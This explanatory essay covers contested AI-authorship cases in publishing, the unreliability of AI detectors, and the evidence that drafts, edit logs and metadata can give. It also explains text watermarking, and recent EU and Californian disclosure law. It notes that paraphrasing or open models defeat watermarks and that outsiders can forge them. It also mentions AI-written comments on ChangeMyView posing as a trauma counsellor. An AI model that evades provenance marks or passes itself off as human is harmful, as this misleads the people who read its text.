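Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry in Dallas, had written a crime novel called *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, won it in an auction with fourteen bidders, and reports of the price range from $2 million to $4 million. On 29 July 2026 the agents withdrew the manuscript, though nobody with a say in the matter claimed to know that AI had written anything. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) quotes the agents' email to publishers, in which they said they were "no longer able to authenticate" how the manuscript had developed.

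The agents said that Falade had assured them during submission that the book was written without AI. They asked again after an editor raised questions, and parts of his account changed. Falade says that nobody asked. He admits using AI for research, and SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) reports that he did so with an open model on his own computer. He says he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages that document the book's development. He also sees a troubling assumption that a Black writer's successful work could not be the writer's own. Niumata, in *The $2.5 Million Question*, notes that other Black authors lost major deals under similar suspicion that year.

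The agents ran no detector, according to SmarterArticles, but some trade publications did, and Falade says that a journalist submitted the book to detection software without permission. The resulting report listed 46 em dashes and 18 sentences using the form "not X, but Y". Such counts mean little without the length of the text. If the report covered an 80,000-word novel, 46 em dashes would be 5.75 per 10,000 words, almost exactly the rate that Pew found on web pages in January 2023. If it covered a 5,000-word extract, the rate would be 92 per 10,000, which is very high for a web page.

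An editor's ear is no more reliable. SmarterArticles describes an experiment by Minerva Suvanto and colleagues in which GPT-4.1 rewrote passages of about 100 words from detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers. Each of 119 people saw five pairs of passages and had ninety seconds to tell the original from the rewrite. They were right 297 times out of 595, about what guessing would give. An editor with a whole manuscript has much more to go on than these readers.

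The agents had to decide whether they could vouch for the book, so the burden of proof fell on Falade. The reason is commercial: in the United States, copyright doesn't protect machine-generated material without enough human authorship, so a publisher that buys such a novel may be paying for an exclusive right it can't enforce. A 20% chance that a model wrote much of a book wouldn't be enough for a court to find against the author, but a buyer about to spend $2 million might reasonably walk away. Outsiders then tend to take the withdrawal as a finding against the author.

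Plagiarism Today finds it telling that the agents gave up a commission of perhaps $300,000. That suggests their doubts were serious, but they have not disclosed the reasons for them.

### Thélyson Orélien's novel

The dispute over the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien began with his wording and moved on to his files. His novel about migration, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die"), was one of the successes of the French literary season when an anonymous account on X accused him of writing it almost entirely with AI. Bock's *Thélyson Orélien, de "phénomène littéraire" à polémique sur l'IA* reports that the press tested the prose again and found old cases of plagiarism. The jury of the Goncourt, France's top book prize, removed the novel from contention after the detector Pangram gave a "100% probability" that it contained machine-generated text. Like Turnitin's percentage,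 that figure is not an error rate.

Orélien answered in October with a letter, sent through the novel's French publisher, Grasset, in which he denied using AI but admitted past plagiarism (The News International, *Author of bestselling novel denies allegations he used AI for writing*, 2026). The plagiarism may affect how far people trust the denial, but it isn't evidence of how this book was written. Orélien said he began the novel in late 2017 and finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019, years before ChatGPT.

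The Canadian publisher, Boréal, at first stood by Orélien but ended the relationship on 21 October. The Straits Times' *Canada publisher says novelist Thelyson Orelien used AI to write novel* (2026) gives the fullest account of Boréal's reasons. Boréal had gathered all the working versions and hired an outside party to analyse them, and the analysis found "traces of AI tags in the metadata of certain documents". Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its text, such as the name of the program that saved it. Boréal said that AI had played a part in the writing process, but that it didn't know how large a part and probably never would. It added that Orélien had declined to give any more information.

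RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026) quotes the author's reply the next day: "the book was written by me". In November the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition, planned for spring 2027, over undisclosed use of AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

The tags are a different kind of evidence from a detector's score, because a writer's style can't produce them. But they don't establish what the AI did, as Legouge (2026) points out in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*. A program might leave them whether it drafted a chapter or only corrected the spelling. An authentic draft from 2019 would be more informative, because someone could compare it with the printed book page by page, and any passage worded the same in both can't have come from ChatGPT. The sensible reading of Boréal's announcement is that some AI tool was used on some of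 the files.

### Eleven drafts and a notebook

In a fourth dispute, a detector contradicted an author's records. The newsletter writer Kathleen Schmidt reposted a letter in which the London agent Sara O'Keefe told colleagues that she was dropping Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, author of the debut novel *Wild Horse Country*. O'Keefe had asked about AI before signing Mertens, whose contract forbade using AI beyond background research. She had also run portions of the book through two detectors, and both had classed them as human-written.

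Then a British publisher ran the book through Pangram's paid version, which indicated AI generation. O'Connor Mertens had given the agent eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plans, and admitted using Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting. O'Keefe suspended all deals and began to unwind those already agreed. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that O'Connor Mertens denies using AI and says her drafts, handwritten notes and research prove she didn't.

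How much should eleven drafts count for? Suppose that 60% of honest novelists can produce a convincing set of drafts, and that 20% of people whose book came from a chatbot can do so too. Producing drafts then favours the author by 3 to 1 (60 / 20). Failing to produce them favours the accusation by only 2 to 1 (80 / 40), because many honest writers simply overwrite their files. (These figures, and all others below without a source, are invented.)

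Pangram's flags on ordinary chatbot prose easily outweigh odds of 3 to 1, but the tests behind this didn't cover a novel that the author had run through Grammarly's correction tools. In the letter, the agent treated the most sophisticated detector as decisive without asking how often it flags such a book. An agent who plans to ask for drafts should also decide beforehand what kind of draft would outweigh a flag, because otherwise the author faces a test that nobody can pass.

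### What each kind of record can show

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Saved drafts and notes | The text grew in stages | Whether a chatbot supplied some of the stages |
| Edit history | When each passage entered the document, and whether it arrived all at once | Where a pasted passage came from |
| Typing log | Someone typed these words, at this speed, with these corrections | Who composed them |
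| AI provider's log | What a user asked and what the model answered | Use of any other model |
| Ordinary metadata | A program left its name in the file | What the program did |
| Signed metadata | Who signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | What happened before the signature |

Many online word processors save an edit history automatically. If 600 words appear in Marta's essay in one second, she pasted them, possibly from her own notes. If the words appear over three evenings, and she starts, abandons and moves sentences along the way, that is good evidence that she worked on the text.

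Typing logs record each keystroke, but even a perfect log doesn't show who composed the words, because a person can type out a text that is open on another screen. Copying usually involves fewer long pauses and less rewording than composing, so the typing pattern is some evidence of which the person was doing. An analyst who wants to rely on it needs error rates measured on people doing both.

Dates need checking as well, because the date on a file comes from the computer's clock and may change when someone copies the file. A date held by a third party is harder to dispute. Falade's WhatsApp messages would be stronger evidence than the drafts if they quote passages from the book, since copies should also exist on other people's phones.

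Of the records in the table, only the AI provider's log could show directly whether Marta asked for an essay or for corrections to one. In 2023 Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues showed that searching such logs could also detect AI output that someone had reworded. They searched 15 million stored outputs for the one closest in meaning to a questioned text. Depending on the test, they recognised 80% to 97% of paraphrased outputs, while wrongly matching 1% of human texts.

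A teacher can't search those logs, though, and few people would want that, since the logs hold millions of users' private conversations. Providers also delete them after a time. A model that runs on someone's own computer, such as the one Falade used for research, has no provider, so no outside log could confirm or refute the account.

Signed metadata relies on a short code that software computes from the file's contents and the signer locks with a private key. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one letter has changed. The C2PA standard, which camera makers, software companies and news organisations developed together, attaches such a signed history to images and documents. It suits photographs better than prose, because copying the words into a new document leaves the signature behind.

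### How a text watermark works

A watermark avoids that problem by placing the signal in the choice of words. Google's version, SynthID, works at the moment when a language model picks its next word. Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in 2024, and a simplified version with one round goes like this:

1. The model assigns its usual probabilities to the possible next words.
2. The software draws two candidates according to those probabilities.
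3. A secret key, combined with the few preceding words, gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. The result looks like a coin toss but is always the same for the same key and words.
4. The candidate with a 1 wins. If both have the same number, the software picks one at random.

SynthID runs about thirty such rounds for each word, as in a knockout tournament. It always draws the candidates from the model's own probabilities, so the text reads normally. Google compared nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, with and without the mark, and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings.

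To test a text, someone with the key recomputes the number for every word and takes the average:

S = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T) / T

Here g is the 0 or 1 for each word and T is the number of words. A person writing unaided doesn't know the key, so S will be close to 0.5. In marked text, when the two candidates are different words, at least one has a 1 three times in four, so the winner averages 0.75. When both draws give the same word, the average stays at 0.5. If each case occurs half the time, S averages 0.625.

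How surprising that is depends on length:

z = 2 × √T × (S − 0.5)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the text scores above the average for unmarked text. For a 600-word essay, z is 6.1, and fewer than one unmarked essay in a billion would score that high. For Dan's 34-word message, z is only 1.5, a score that about one unmarked message in fourteen would reach.

Paraphrasing weakens the mark because each number depends on the preceding words as well as on the word itself. Changing one word therefore also spoils the evidence from the next few. If rewriting leaves only a fifth of the essay's numbers intact, S falls to 0.525 and z to 1.2, a score that about one unmarked essay in nine would reach. Translation into another language and back does similar damage. Text that allows little choice of wording, such as a list of capital cities or a light correction of Marta's own sentences,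 never carries much of a mark.

Marta benefits because her style has no effect on the test. The coin tosses depend on the key, so her formal, predictable English is no more likely to match them than anyone else's, and the false positive rate can be calculated in advance. If a chatbot's operator applies the watermark, imitation doesn't remove it, because a chatbot that writes exactly like Marta still uses the key to choose its words.

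That condition can fail because the mark comes from the software that picks the words, not from the model's parameters, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it with software that adds no mark. Suppose that half of all machine-written essays come from models with a watermark, and that the test finds 90% of those. It then misses 55% of machine essays, so a result of "no watermark" has a likelihood ratio of about 0.55 and is only weak evidence that a person wrote the essay. A positive result is strong evidence that a particular company's model produced the wording.

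Each company also holds its own key, so a teacher would need access to several tests. OpenAI said in August 2024 that it had built an accurate text watermark but was still weighing whether to release it, partly because the mark could stigmatise non-native speakers who use AI as a writing aid. Researchers have shown that outsiders can learn enough about some watermarks to forge them, which could put a machine's mark on a person's text.

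### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, makes marking a legal duty. Two of its rules matter most for text.

The first duty requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, as far as that is technically feasible. Systems that only assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially change what the user put in, are exempt. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50, but people can still run a downloaded model without the mark. In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the rule now covers older systems too.

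Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to publish text that informs the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated or manipulated the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that reviews an AI-written report and takes editorial responsibility for it therefore doesn't have to label it. Companies that breach Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

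In December 2025 the European Commission published the first draft of a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, and it planned to finish the code before the duties began. According to the draft, no single technique is good enough, so providers should combine several, such as signed metadata and a watermark, and offer a free way to check for them.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, after an amendment postponed it from January. It requires providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, and to offer a free tool that detects it. The penalty is $5,000 for each violation. The Act does not cover text. An older Californian law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only when the purpose is to encourage a sale or influence a vote.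 The comments that researchers posted on ChangeMyView had neither purpose.

None of these laws would have settled the publishing disputes or Marta's case. Neither a novel nor a student's essay informs the public on a matter of public interest in the sense of Article 50. Where a duty to disclose existed, it came from a contract or a house rule, and these define AI use differently. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), on a similar dispute over the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, quotes one proposal for where to draw the line. Under that proposal, spelling and grammar checks would be acceptable, as would outlining and research if the writer discloses them, but asking a system for ideas would give it authority over the creative process.

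A duty to disclose also has to work when writers have an incentive to stay silent. Entangled Text reports that Coral Hart, who claims to have written 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names, advises authors not to disclose their AI use. If publishers cancel the books of authors who admit to any AI use, but can't prove it against those who deny it, many writers will think her advice is sound.

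### Finding the writer, or holding the publisher answerable

One way to deal with a text of doubtful origin is to find out who or what wrote it. The other is to hold whoever publishes or sends it responsible for it, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Some courts and tribunals have already held people and companies responsible for machine-written text because they presented it to others, without needing a detector. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using AI for assistance, but said lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

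This approach makes sense because a false or defamatory statement does the same harm whoever drafted it, and the rule still works when imitation is too good to detect. It also spares writers like Marta from having to prove that their style is their own. Dan needs nothing more, because Marta sent the message and whether the boiler is broken doesn't depend on who wrote it.

But some decisions depend on who or what wrote the text. Marta's teacher is grading what Marta can do, and an accurate essay by a chatbot doesn't show that. A prize jury rewards a writer, and a publisher buys a copyright that exists only if a person did enough of the work. Readers on ChangeMyView who answered a supposed trauma counsellor would have wanted to know that the counsellor didn't exist, even if every argument in the comment was sound. And when a text comes from an anonymous account, there may be nobody to hold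 responsible for it.

Looking for evidence of who wrote a text puts a heavy burden on the accused. Publishers Weekly quotes Noorda asking how authors who haven't used AI will prove the "humanness" of their writing. Plagiarism Today advises authors to write in software that keeps a history, and to save and back up everything. This is prudent, but it favours people who knew in advance that they would need a defence. If readers mainly suspect writers whose English sounds unusual, or whom they don't expect to write well, those writers will also face most of the demands for records. Falade's complaint about race is a claim of this kind, and the public evidence can neither confirm nor refute it.

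Strict answerability can also be unfair. Under that rule, Ballard would answer for the book because it carried her name, whether or not she knew what the hired acquaintance had done. A publisher could still consider what she knew when deciding how to respond. Instead of cancelling the book, it could publish it with a disclosure or let an author withdraw the affected passages.

The two approaches can work together. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors doesn't accept a chatbot as an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work. It asks human authors to disclose their use of AI and holds them responsible for everything they submit. A teacher can do something similar by asking every student, not only those with suspicious essays, to explain their argument in person soon after handing it in. The conversation tests whether Marta understands the essay but doesn't prove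 that she wrote it. A shy student or one who speaks English hesitantly may also do badly for other reasons, so the conversation should count as one more piece of evidence.

### When someone disowns a genuine message

People can also use doubt about machines to disown their own words. The lawyers Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2019. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a person can dismiss a real recording as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a report of a scandal misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen it on video. This suggests that text is easy to disown, though the study covered politicians' claims about news and doesn't show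 how a court or a landlord would react.

Suppose Dan receives a text in Marta's name saying that she will move out on 31 March, and in April she denies having written it. If she means that a chatbot wrote the message and she sent it, she is responsible for it under the rule that senders answer for what they send. If she means that she never sent it, that rule doesn't help, because the question is whether she is the sender.

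The message is again too short for its wording to help, so Dan should look at how it reached him. The phone company's records may show that a message left her number at that minute. An email often carries a signature from the sender's mail provider, which can confirm that the message passed through that provider's system and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.

Such records identify a number or an account, but someone other than the owner may have been using it, as David Hodgson did when he texted from Jenny Nicholl's phone. If Marta replied to Dan's answer, or told her sister the moving date the same evening, it is much less likely that someone else sent the message.
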